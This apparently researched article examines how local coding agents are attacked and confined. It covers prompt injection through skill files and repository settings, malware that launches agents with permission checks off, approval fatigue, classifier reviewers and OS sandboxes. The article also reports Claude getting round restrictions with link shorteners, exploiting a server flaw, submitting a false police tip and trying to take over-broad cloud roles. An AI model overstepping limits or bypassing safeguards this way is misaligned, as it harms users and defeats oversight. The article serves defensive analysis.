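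Agents also have add-ons. A plugin can include skills (text files that explain how to do a particular job) and connections to MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill file becomes part of the model's instructions, so hostile text in an otherwise useful skill is prompt injection from a source the user has already chosen to trust. An MCP server on the internet is even harder to check, because its operator can change what it returns without changing the plugin.

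*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 hostile skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. These rates apply once a hostile skill is installed. They don't measure how many such skills are in circulation, and they may not carry over to Codex or Claude Code.

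Plugin marketplaces guard against later tampering by tying each plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot of its code. Users then keep getting the version that somebody reviewed. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this defense in four agents. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agents requested the reviewed snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git, the version control system, deliver different code under the same identifier. The agent would then report a normal installation of the reviewed version.

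The attacker needs to control the repository, as the operator of ChainDrop did with keyv, but the victim doesn't need to do anything. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the agent installs the replacement automatically and that no marketplace can fix the flaw, so users have to update the agent itself. On 21 September, Constantin reported that updates had fixed the flaw in Claude Code (from version 2.1.179) and Codex (from 0.146.0), that Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot, and that Google would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix is one line of code that compares the snapshot on the disk with the one requested.

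Attackers can also put malicious settings files in a repository. Agents typically ask whether the user trusts a folder before they act on its settings, but several have acted before getting an answer. In February 2026 the security company Check Point described two such flaws in Claude Code, which Anthropic had already fixed. One let a repository's settings run shell commands before the user had agreed, and the other could send the user's API key to an attacker's server before the trust prompt appeared. Check Point had also found that Codex started programs named in a project's settings without asking. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025.

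The same kind of problem has since turned up in Git's own settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a repository's Git configuration run commands through seven agents. Four remained unpatched when the article appeared in September. Ordinary cloning doesn't copy this configuration, so the danger comes from repositories that arrive with their .git directory included, such as in an archive someone sends.

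Vendors can fix an agent that acts before the user answers whether they trust a folder. It is harder to fix the fact that the user answers only once, while the folder's contents keep changing. ChainDrop added its settings files to repositories that its victims' colleagues already worked in and had probably trusted months earlier.

### Malware that starts the agent

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. The attacker had exploited a weakness in the project's automated GitHub workflow to steal its npm publishing token. The malicious versions ran an install script that collected environment variables, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Investigators named the attack s1ngularity after these repositories.

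The script also checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission questions turned off and a prompt to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets and write down their locations. This gave the attacker a search tool that the victim had already installed, logged in to and paid for. A prompt contains little that an antivirus program would recognize, and an agent can notice a promising file in an unusual place that a fixed list would miss.

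The agents did not reliably follow the attacker's instructions. Wiz found that the attacker kept rewording the prompt during the attack, and that models refused a version mentioning penetration testing (the authorized testing of a system's defenses). GitGuardian found an AI client on only about a third of the compromised systems, so the attacker had no agent to use on the rest.

Agents therefore can't account for most of the damage. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the uploaded data. The attacker used GitHub tokens stolen by ordinary code to make private repositories public, and Wiz put the total at 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories. The attacker included the agents as an experiment, and the attack worked without them.

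A coding agent leaves files on the machine that an attacker can use, even if it never runs a hostile prompt. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) presents a toolkit that maps the files left by Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI.

### Does an agent only do the same things faster?

A skeptic can reasonably argue from these examples that an agent is like a fast, rather trusting developer, and that the remedies are the ones developers should have adopted anyway. A developer who followed the setup notes in the 0DIN repository would have run the same script. Fake packages and malicious extensions had already caught people for years, and s1ngularity stole its tokens with ordinary code.

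However, an agent's speed alone adds risk. Someone who installs a new library twice a week has time to look at its page, but nobody can do that for every package an agent installs during a busy task. Using an agent also means that a person who might have become suspicious no longer reads the material. NVIDIA describes a planted bug report about a Windows feature that the software never had, with a command to reproduce the supposed error. A human maintainer would probably realize that the feature didn't exist, while an agent might run the command. This is a prediction, and newer models may detect more, but the 0DIN demonstration worked because no person was reading the script.

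The argument that a coding agent adds little risk is weakest when the task is only to read code. A developer can study a suspicious library in a text editor in reasonable safety, as long as nothing runs. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute built an attack in which they asked agents to check an untrusted library for security problems, and the library's contents led to the attacker's code running on the machine. Without a sandbox, using an agent that can run commands to inspect hostile code can be as dangerous as installing that code.

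Attackers can also test an attack on a coding agent before using it. A phisher can't try an email on its recipient beforehand, but anyone can install Codex or Claude Code and revise a malicious file until it works most of the time. Forever measured its success rates this way, on the same products that victims use.

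## Why not rely on approval prompts, command lists or a well-trained model?

Without a sandbox, a developer can require approval for each command, allow only commands on a list, or rely on a model trained to refuse hostile instructions. Each stops some attacks, and agent makers have improved all three.

### Asking the developer

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that its average user was a developer, who can read shell commands, knows which ones delete files and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. A developer also knows things the agent may not, such as whether a database is a disposable test copy.

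Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Its usage data showed users approving about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. A better test is how people respond when a prompt shows something dangerous.

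Anthropic ran that test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session.

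The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers with real keys on their workstations might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support a product that replaces the prompts. But even if developers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy rather than recklessness. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, with a heading that says these users "don't intervene much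 more often".

Resilient Cyber's reading is persuasive for ordinary coding mistakes. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong module can stop it and restore the files from version control, so watching the agent's overall direction may be a better use of attention than reading each command. But it is worse supervision against credential theft, because a command can read a key and upload it in less than a second, often without printing anything, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo the upload.

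People do review some requests carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge, and users may reject some for reasons of taste, but plans are also rarer, and the difference suggests that prompts work better when there are few of them. NVIDIA recommends reserving prompts for actions that would break the sandbox's rules, and asking again every time. If the agent remembers that a developer once allowed an edit to a shell startup file, a later malicious edit to the same file needs no approval.

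### Listing the permitted commands

A command allowlist removes many of these prompts. Fatigue and hostile text don't affect how it applies its rules, and a team can read and agree on those rules in advance. A narrow rule that lets the agent run a code formatter saves time at little risk.

An allowlist rule matches the text of a command, but the command's effect depends on other files. For example, most JavaScript developers would allow `npm test`, which runs whatever script the project's package.json file defines as "test". That script usually runs the test files, which the agent edits as part of its normal work. Permission to run the test suite is therefore permission to run any code in the tests, including code the agent adds later. The same rule would allow a test that checks whether a function adds two numbers and a test that opens a file in the developer's home directory.

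NVIDIA notes that attackers often use this kind of indirection, reaching a restricted tool through an approved one.

Many developers also write rules far broader than `npm test`. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node with any arguments. The agent can write a program and run it through the interpreter, so the second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

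A list of forbidden commands is weaker still, because its author has to think of every program that can read a file or open a connection. NVIDIA says limits enforced by the operating system should make command lists redundant, though a list may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

### Training the model to resist

Modern models are hard to fool with a single attempt. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on the first attempt. The success rate rose to between 5% and 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can change the text in response to earlier failures.

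Even a small failure rate becomes a large risk over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, this gives 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The measured 5% to 6% is lower than 9.5%, but rounding could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and gives about 6% for 100 attempts.

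Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The same text given to the same model tends to have the same result, so repeating a failed attack gains less than the formula predicts, while rewriting it may gain more. Dependence matters most when one attack reaches many people. If 10,000 agents read hostile files and the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But most files may fool almost no agents, while a few fool a large share. An attacker who tests on the same products beforehand, as Forever Security did, can discard the failures and release only a file that works. The benchmark average is then a poor measure of the danger to a developer whose agent reads that file.

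Newer results look better for Claude. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents in July 2026 with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Each product ran both with its automatic reviewer on and with permission checks off.

| Agent and model | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
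| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. In Codex, the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. The comparison is limited because all the agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the vendors' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published. In addition, the attacks targeted Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and the Gray Swan results show how much an attacker can gain by adapting to the specific model under attack.

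Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If all ten always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 72, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

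### A second model as the reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic announced auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, as the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. One scans the text the agent reads and adds a warning if it looks like prompt injection. The other is a classifier, a separate model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly.

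Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of real use. A slower second pass rechecks the flagged actions and cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but it also clears some actions that the first pass had rightly flagged. In tests on real "overeager" actions, where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7%.

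Later tests used different material, so they don't show a simple trend. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. In a trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on deliberately hostile actions fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled study.

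Auto mode is clearly better than a developer who approves everything. Willison (2026) accepts this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post responding to the announcement, but asks for independent confirmation and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic itself says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each command carefully.

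Adding a human reviewer to the classifier may help less than one would expect. In the study of paid testers, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Other loosely worded requests are likely to cause the same error.

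### When the request looks legitimate

In Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs, a more serious case of the same weakness. This was direct prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

The exercise also shows that a model can resist an average of 99.9% of injection attempts on a benchmark and still fail 96% of the time on one well-chosen prompt.

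Anthropic has since tightened auto mode. The classifier should now never approve sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This would probably block the February prompt, but only if the classifier recognizes that the command uploads secrets.

A malicious package may show no recognizable signs of an attack. Willison imagines a project whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a small helper package before running the tests, but the helper steals data. The commands look like normal test preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch them. In the ChainDrop attack, an agent that installed keyv 6.0.0 didn't need to follow any hostile instructions, because the project already listed keyv or something that depended on it. By default, auto mode makes an exception for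 installing packages that a project already declares. The exception is sensible because an agent can't do much work without installing dependencies, but it means that even a model immune to prompt injection could have run the worm.

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, and command lists have the same weakness. In other cases, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

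According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July it submitted a form to the police with a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported over the summer. In three of those incidents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models running without their usual cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The October cases show that an agent can treat a restriction as a problem to solve in order to finish its task. They come from evaluations and Anthropic's internal use, so they don't show how often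 an agent on a workstation would misbehave. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded in part by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

### A limit that doesn't depend on judgment

Developer approval, classifier review and the model's own choice of commands all depend on judging whether a command is a good idea. An attacker can try to influence each of those judgments, and an ambiguous request can also skew them. A sandbox instead enforces fixed rules. If those rules block access to the AWS credentials file, the operating system refuses to open it for any command inside the sandbox, however reasonable the explanation for the command. Either that rule or one against connecting to unknown hosts would have prevented all 24 thefts in the phishing exercise.

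A sandbox still depends on the judgment of whoever writes its rules, and on later judgments if the agent can waive them. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive hostile text, or a click from a tired user, can get that process to run a command without the limits. A sandbox that lets commands run outside it after an approval prompt therefore keeps some of the weakness of approval prompts, though users see far fewer of them.

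A sandbox can't determine whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Both actions might use the same credential and host, so a limit on files and connections would allow both or block both. Auto mode detected the mismatch with the request. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A developer whose sandbox allows connections to that site would need a reviewer to stop Claude from publishing there.

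A model and a person can also divide the work of reviewing actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a substitute for auto mode that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. People who approve almost everything when asked hundreds of times a day may read each request more carefully if they get only a few.

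## How does the operating system confine the commands an agent runs?

A program can't read a disk or use a network card by itself. It has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, and the kernel either does the work or returns an error. A sandbox adds rules at this point, so the kernel checks whether this process may open this path, in addition to its usual check of the file's owner.

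On macOS and Linux, the agent program runs a command such as `npm test` through a small launcher, which gives up most of its own access before running the command. The command is therefore confined from its first instruction and can't regain the access the launcher gave up.

### Why an install script is confined too

When a process with limits starts another process, the kernel applies the same limits to the new one. Suppose an agent runs `npm install` inside a sandbox. The shell starts npm, npm starts a package's install script, and the script starts a program it has just downloaded. All of them have the shell's limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit Codex's limits. ChainDrop's main malware restarted itself as a background process to keep running after the install command ended, but a background process started inside a sandbox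 still has the sandbox's limits.

A command that starts outside the sandbox has no sandbox restrictions for its child processes to inherit. If a developer lets `npm install` run outside the sandbox because it needs the package registry, every install script it launches also runs outside the sandbox.

The limits also don't extend to programs already running. A confined process may be able to use one of them to act on its behalf, as happened with the planted AGENTS.md file and a macOS service. Many such programs take requests through Unix sockets, local connections that appear as files. Anthropic warns that access to the socket for Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively gives access to the whole machine. A sandbox has to block these channels as well as restrict files.

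### macOS: Seatbelt

The macOS kernel has a sandbox called Seatbelt. An agent generates a profile, which is a list of rules in Seatbelt's language, and passes it to the tool `sandbox-exec` along with the command.

Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why the code editor Cursor uses Seatbelt on macOS. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for its app store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited the trust placed in Cursor. Containers would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

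Seatbelt dates from 2007, and Apple deprecated it in 2016. The kernel still enforces its rules, and Chrome still relies on it, so Apple is unlikely to remove it suddenly. But because it is deprecated, Apple could drop it from the next version of macOS, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all depend on it.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an especially strict profile that denies everything by default. It then allows a command to read system libraries, its own programming tools and the workspace, to write in the workspace and a temporary directory, and to run programs from the tools' directory. The command can't use the network or start other processes. The ban on new processes would stop npm from working, so the profile suits a research prototype better than everyday development.

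Rule order matters because Seatbelt applies the last rule that matches. If a profile denies `.env` files and then allows the whole workspace, a command can read `.env`. Reversing the two rules protects the file. macOS normally treats `.VSCODE` and `.vscode` as the same directory, so Commey's rules ignore capitalization.

### Linux: bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

Linux has several separate mechanisms, which each agent combines in its own way.

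Bubblewrap is a small open-source program, run as `bwrap`, that confines a command with namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the directory tree or the network connections. Bubblewrap gives the command a new directory tree containing only what the policy allows. The tree might include read-only system directories, a writable workspace, and an empty directory in place of the developer's home, so a process that tries to read an SSH key there finds no such file. *Aegis OS* hides the home directory this way, which also protects credentials in places that nobody thought to list.

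Claude Code gives each sandboxed command a separate network namespace with no connection to the real network. Any traffic has to go through the sandbox proxy.

An ordinary user can create these namespaces only from within a user namespace, which gives the user administrator rights over the new namespaces but not over the machine. Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces since version 24.04 because they expose parts of the kernel that attackers have exploited. Anthropic's instructions exempt only `bwrap` from the restriction, which is safer than running the command in OpenAI's instructions that lifts it for every program.

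Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files without building a new directory tree. The process lists the directories it needs and what it may do in each, then applies the list to itself. Neither the process nor its children can later remove these restrictions, though they can add more. Landlock rules only grant access, so making the workspace writable except for `.git` would mean listing everything else in the workspace separately.

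Seccomp filters system calls. It can stop a process from creating certain kinds of socket, but it can't restrict which files the process opens. The call to open a file passes the file's path as a memory address, and the filter can't read what is stored there. Agents therefore combine seccomp with a mechanism that can restrict access to specific files.

Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock. It hides the files listed in a project's `.cursorignore` by covering them with copies that sandboxed commands can't read or change. Betts and colleagues say finding and covering these files is the slowest part of their Linux sandbox. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex also used Landlock and seccomp in November 2025. Codex moved to bubblewrap and seccomp in version 0.115.

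Claude Code's optional seccomp filter supplements bubblewrap by blocking Unix sockets. The filter is especially important on WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, because WSL2 starts Windows programs through a Unix socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command could start a Windows program outside the sandbox.

Seatbelt checks its rules whenever a process uses a file, whereas bubblewrap has to arrange the directory tree before the command starts. So under bubblewrap, Claude Code prevents a command from creating a forbidden settings file by putting an empty read-only file at that file's path while the command runs. If the session is killed, the empty file can remain and stop Claude Code from saving settings later.

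### Windows

Codex had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, joined the project in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or run everything without limits. Wiesen considered three Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer is for apps that know in advance what they need, while a coding agent may run almost any developer tool.
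- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, separate from the developer's real project and tools. Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To use them, Codex would have had to mark the workspace as less trusted, which would have let every other low-trust program on the machine write there.

OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. The prototype gave the sandbox an identity that Windows could use in file permissions, then started each command with a write-restricted token. Windows allowed a write only if the permissions granted it to both the developer's account and at least one identity on the token's list. Codex granted the sandbox's identity permission to write in the workspace but not in `.git` or in folders that hold agent settings.

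The prototype's network limits were much weaker. They relied on environment variables that directed traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore these and open its own connection. Windows Firewall couldn't block such connections selectively, because it had no way to apply a rule only to processes with a particular restricted token. Codex now runs commands under separate local accounts, and the firewall blocks one of these accounts from all outbound connections. An administrator has to approve the setup. Where company policy prevents that, Codex can still use the older method, which OpenAI describes as weaker.

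The setup lets the sandbox accounts read most of the developer's profile folder because many ordinary tools need files from it. Without this permission, the separate accounts could also have protected most of the developer's credentials, since Windows users normally can't read each other's profile folders. The setup excludes `~/.ssh` and a few other folders because OpenSSH gives a warning if another account can read a key.

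Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so developers on Windows have to run it in WSL2 to sandbox it. Cursor also uses WSL2 for its sandbox on Windows.

### Working through a short policy

Suppose a developer keeps a project in `~/code/shop` and wants the agent's commands to write only there and in a temporary directory. Commands should be able to read the system's programs and libraries but not the rest of the home directory, and should have no direct network access. In pseudocode:

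```
for each command and every process it starts:

    anything not listed       no access
    /usr, /bin, /lib, /etc    read
    ~                         no access
    ~/code/shop               read and write
    ~/code/shop/.git/hooks    read
    ~/code/shop/.env          no access
    /tmp/agent-shop           read and write
    network                   sandbox proxy only

    if two rules cover a path, apply the one for the narrower path
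```

When the agent runs `npm test`, the kernel lets the shell start Node from `/usr/bin`. The tests then read the project's source files. Two rules cover those files, one that blocks reads in the home directory and one that allows reads in the project. The project's rule applies because its path is more specific. If a malicious library in the tests tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel blocks it because only the home directory's rule covers that path. The kernel also stops the library from adding a line to `~/.zshrc`, a shell startup file.

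Some legitimate steps would fail as well. Many developers install Node with a version manager that keeps it in `~/.nvm`, where the sandboxed shell can't find it. The developer could add a rule for that folder, but the rule should allow only reading, because a command that could write there could replace the copy of Node the developer uses outside the sandbox. npm keeps a cache in `~/.npm`, which the developer could move to the temporary directory. If the project uses private packages, npm may need the token in `~/.npmrc`, but a rule that lets npm read the token would also let every install script read it.

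The policy doesn't cover inherited environment variables such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so the launcher has to remove them before it starts the command. Claude Code removes only the variables that the user lists.

All three products can hide the home directory, at least on macOS and Linux, but each has details that are easy to get wrong. In Claude Code, a rule for the path `.` refers to the project if it is in the project's settings, but to `~/.claude` if it is in the user's settings, which would leave the project unreadable. A newer setting blocks reads outside the working directories without path rules.

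OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar system for Codex, still in beta in mid-2026, in which a profile can allow or deny access to each path. However, Codex ignores the profile if any settings file it loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` option, so one forgotten line can disable a developer's rules for `~/.ssh`.

### Settings files inside the workspace

If a sandbox lets a command write anywhere in the workspace, the command can easily escape through handoff files, such as the settings of the editor, git or the agent itself. The ChainDrop worm used such files, although it added them through GitHub.

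Agents therefore keep some files in the workspace read-only. Claude Code protects its own settings, the settings folders of common editors, shell startup files, and git's configuration and hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. Users can't exempt any of these files with a rule, and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation entirely. Cursor protects a similar list of files. Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, which is simpler and stricter, but even an ordinary commit then has to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation describes protection for the agent folders `.codex` and `.agents` only if they already exist.

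These lists can't be complete, because some tools recognize a directory by its contents. Git accepts a directory of any name as a repository if it contains the right files, and may then run commands from the repository's configuration. Claude Code now prevents a sandboxed command from turning the top of the workspace into such a repository. Commey makes similar rules for the files that mark a Python virtual environment, because an editor may run the Python program it finds inside.

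An agent also has to edit some files that will run later, such as tests and build scripts. If the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, any code the agent or a malicious package added to them runs with the developer's full access.

### What the products do by default

The defaults below are for local use and come from Anthropic's documentation (October 2026), OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (mid-2026) and Cursor's *Run Modes* (November 2026). Cursor has since become Grok Build but kept the same agent program, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

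| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | On for shell commands that can run in it |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer | Files outside the workspace without asking |
| Writing | Workspace and a temporary directory | Workspace and temporary directories | Workspace and temporary directories |
| Network | No hosts until approved | Off | A built-in list of package registries and developer sites |
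| If the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may retry it outside, usually after approval | Codex asks for approval to go beyond the limits | The agent may retry it outside after a classifier reviews it |
| If the sandbox can't run | Commands run without it | Codex gives a warning at startup on Linux | The classifier reviews commands that can't use it |
| Windows | WSL2 only | Native Windows or WSL2 | WSL2 |

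The Claude Code column describes its behavior after the developer turns on the sandbox. Codex may start in a stricter read-only mode if the folder isn't under version control or the developer hasn't yet trusted it.

All three let commands read far more than a project needs, because build and test tools read files from many places and fail in confusing ways if some are missing. As a result, a malicious install script can usually read the developer's keys even inside the sandbox, and only the network limits can stop it from sending them out. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a mode that limits reading to the workspace, approved paths and necessary system files, but developers have to select it.

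When the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands unconfined by default, which is the riskiest default in the table. This could happen to every command if a developer turned the sandbox on and then moved the settings to a new Linux computer without bubblewrap. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead. To test the sandbox, the developer has to ask Claude to run a command, because commands typed at Claude Code's own `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

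Users can also easily overlook that a Claude Code permission rule allowing a command lets the agent rerun it outside the sandbox without a prompt. Many users have rules that allow Python or Node with any arguments. If a script fails inside the sandbox because it tried to read a forbidden file, such a rule lets the agent rerun it with full access. Retries outside the sandbox also need no approval if the user has turned off permission checks. Claude Code's strict mode blocks all such retries.

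A downloaded project can also change these limits. In Cursor, a project's sandbox file takes priority over the developer's, so it can switch from the mode that restricts reading back to the permissive one. Team policies and some built-in rules still apply. Claude Code doesn't let a project turn off file isolation, but a project's settings can normally list commands to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code ignores that list if an administrator has required the sandbox or the developer disabled retries when starting the session.

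### What stays outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that blocks `~/.ssh` doesn't stop the built-in file-reading tool from opening files there.

This gap makes little difference against a malicious package, because an install script can't call the agent's built-in tools. It matters for prompt injection, because a model that follows hostile instructions could read a key with the file tool, which puts the key in the conversation, and then try to send it out with another tool. Preventing that depends on permission rules and on the approval prompt or classifier. Cursor's read-access setting narrows the gap because it applies to the agent's file tools as well as to sandboxed commands.

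Several helper programs also run with the developer's full access. In Claude Code, they include local MCP servers, the language servers that analyze code, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Editor extensions and any commands the developer types in an ordinary terminal also run outside the sandbox. If the agent suggests an install command and the developer pastes it into such a terminal, the install script gets the developer's full access.

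Anthropic also offers its sandbox software as a separate open-source package, which a developer can use to confine the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools and helpers. A container or virtual machine can do the same with more overhead.

### Fewer prompts, but some tools fail

A sandbox also makes an agent more convenient, because the agent no longer has to ask before every harmless command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The first figure counts permission prompts among Anthropic's own staff and the second counts how often agents stopped, so they can't be used to rank Claude Code's sandbox against Cursor's.

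The number of approval prompts could fall a lot because asking about every change interrupts so much work. Zhao's *Aegis OS* examined 52 real agent sessions with about 28,000 tool calls. Asking before every change would have interrupted 53% of calls, and an allowlist of common commands would have reduced that to 29%.

The 84% figure is better evidence that a sandbox saves time than that it makes approvals safer, because most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command even after seeing few prompts. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

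The sandbox stops being convenient when ordinary tools fail inside it. In October 2025 one Cursor user complained, in *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025), that the sandbox "just struggles and fails simple commands for me". Another, in *How do I disable sandbox when agent wants to run commands?* (2025), wanted to turn it off for work in the Go programming language. A reply explained how, and the user was satisfied. These are only two complaints, from soon after Cursor introduced the feature, but they show how easily a compatibility problem can lead users to turn the sandbox off.

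*Codex tip*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes errors on Windows that may make it seem that Codex needs full access to the computer. One likely cause is the Microsoft Store version of PowerShell, which Codex's separate sandbox account may be unable to start. Installing PowerShell with Microsoft's ordinary installer can fix the problem without giving Codex more access.

An agent may not understand why a command failed. In Cursor's early tests, agents kept repeating the same blocked command. Betts and colleagues changed the error messages to state which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend asking for more access. Agents then recovered much better, but recommending more access also encourages them to ask to leave the sandbox.

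Claude Code's documentation lists many tools that are incompatible with its sandbox. Docker doesn't work in it. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify secure connections, and so may Terraform, which manages cloud servers. Most database drivers can't connect, even to an approved host, because they don't use the sandbox proxy.

Many of these tools hold valuable credentials, so running them outside the sandbox is risky. For example, a rule that excludes every `gh` command from the sandbox lets the agent use the developer's GitHub login without file or network limits. Claude Code still applies its usual permission checks to these commands, but it can run them without asking if another rule already allows them.

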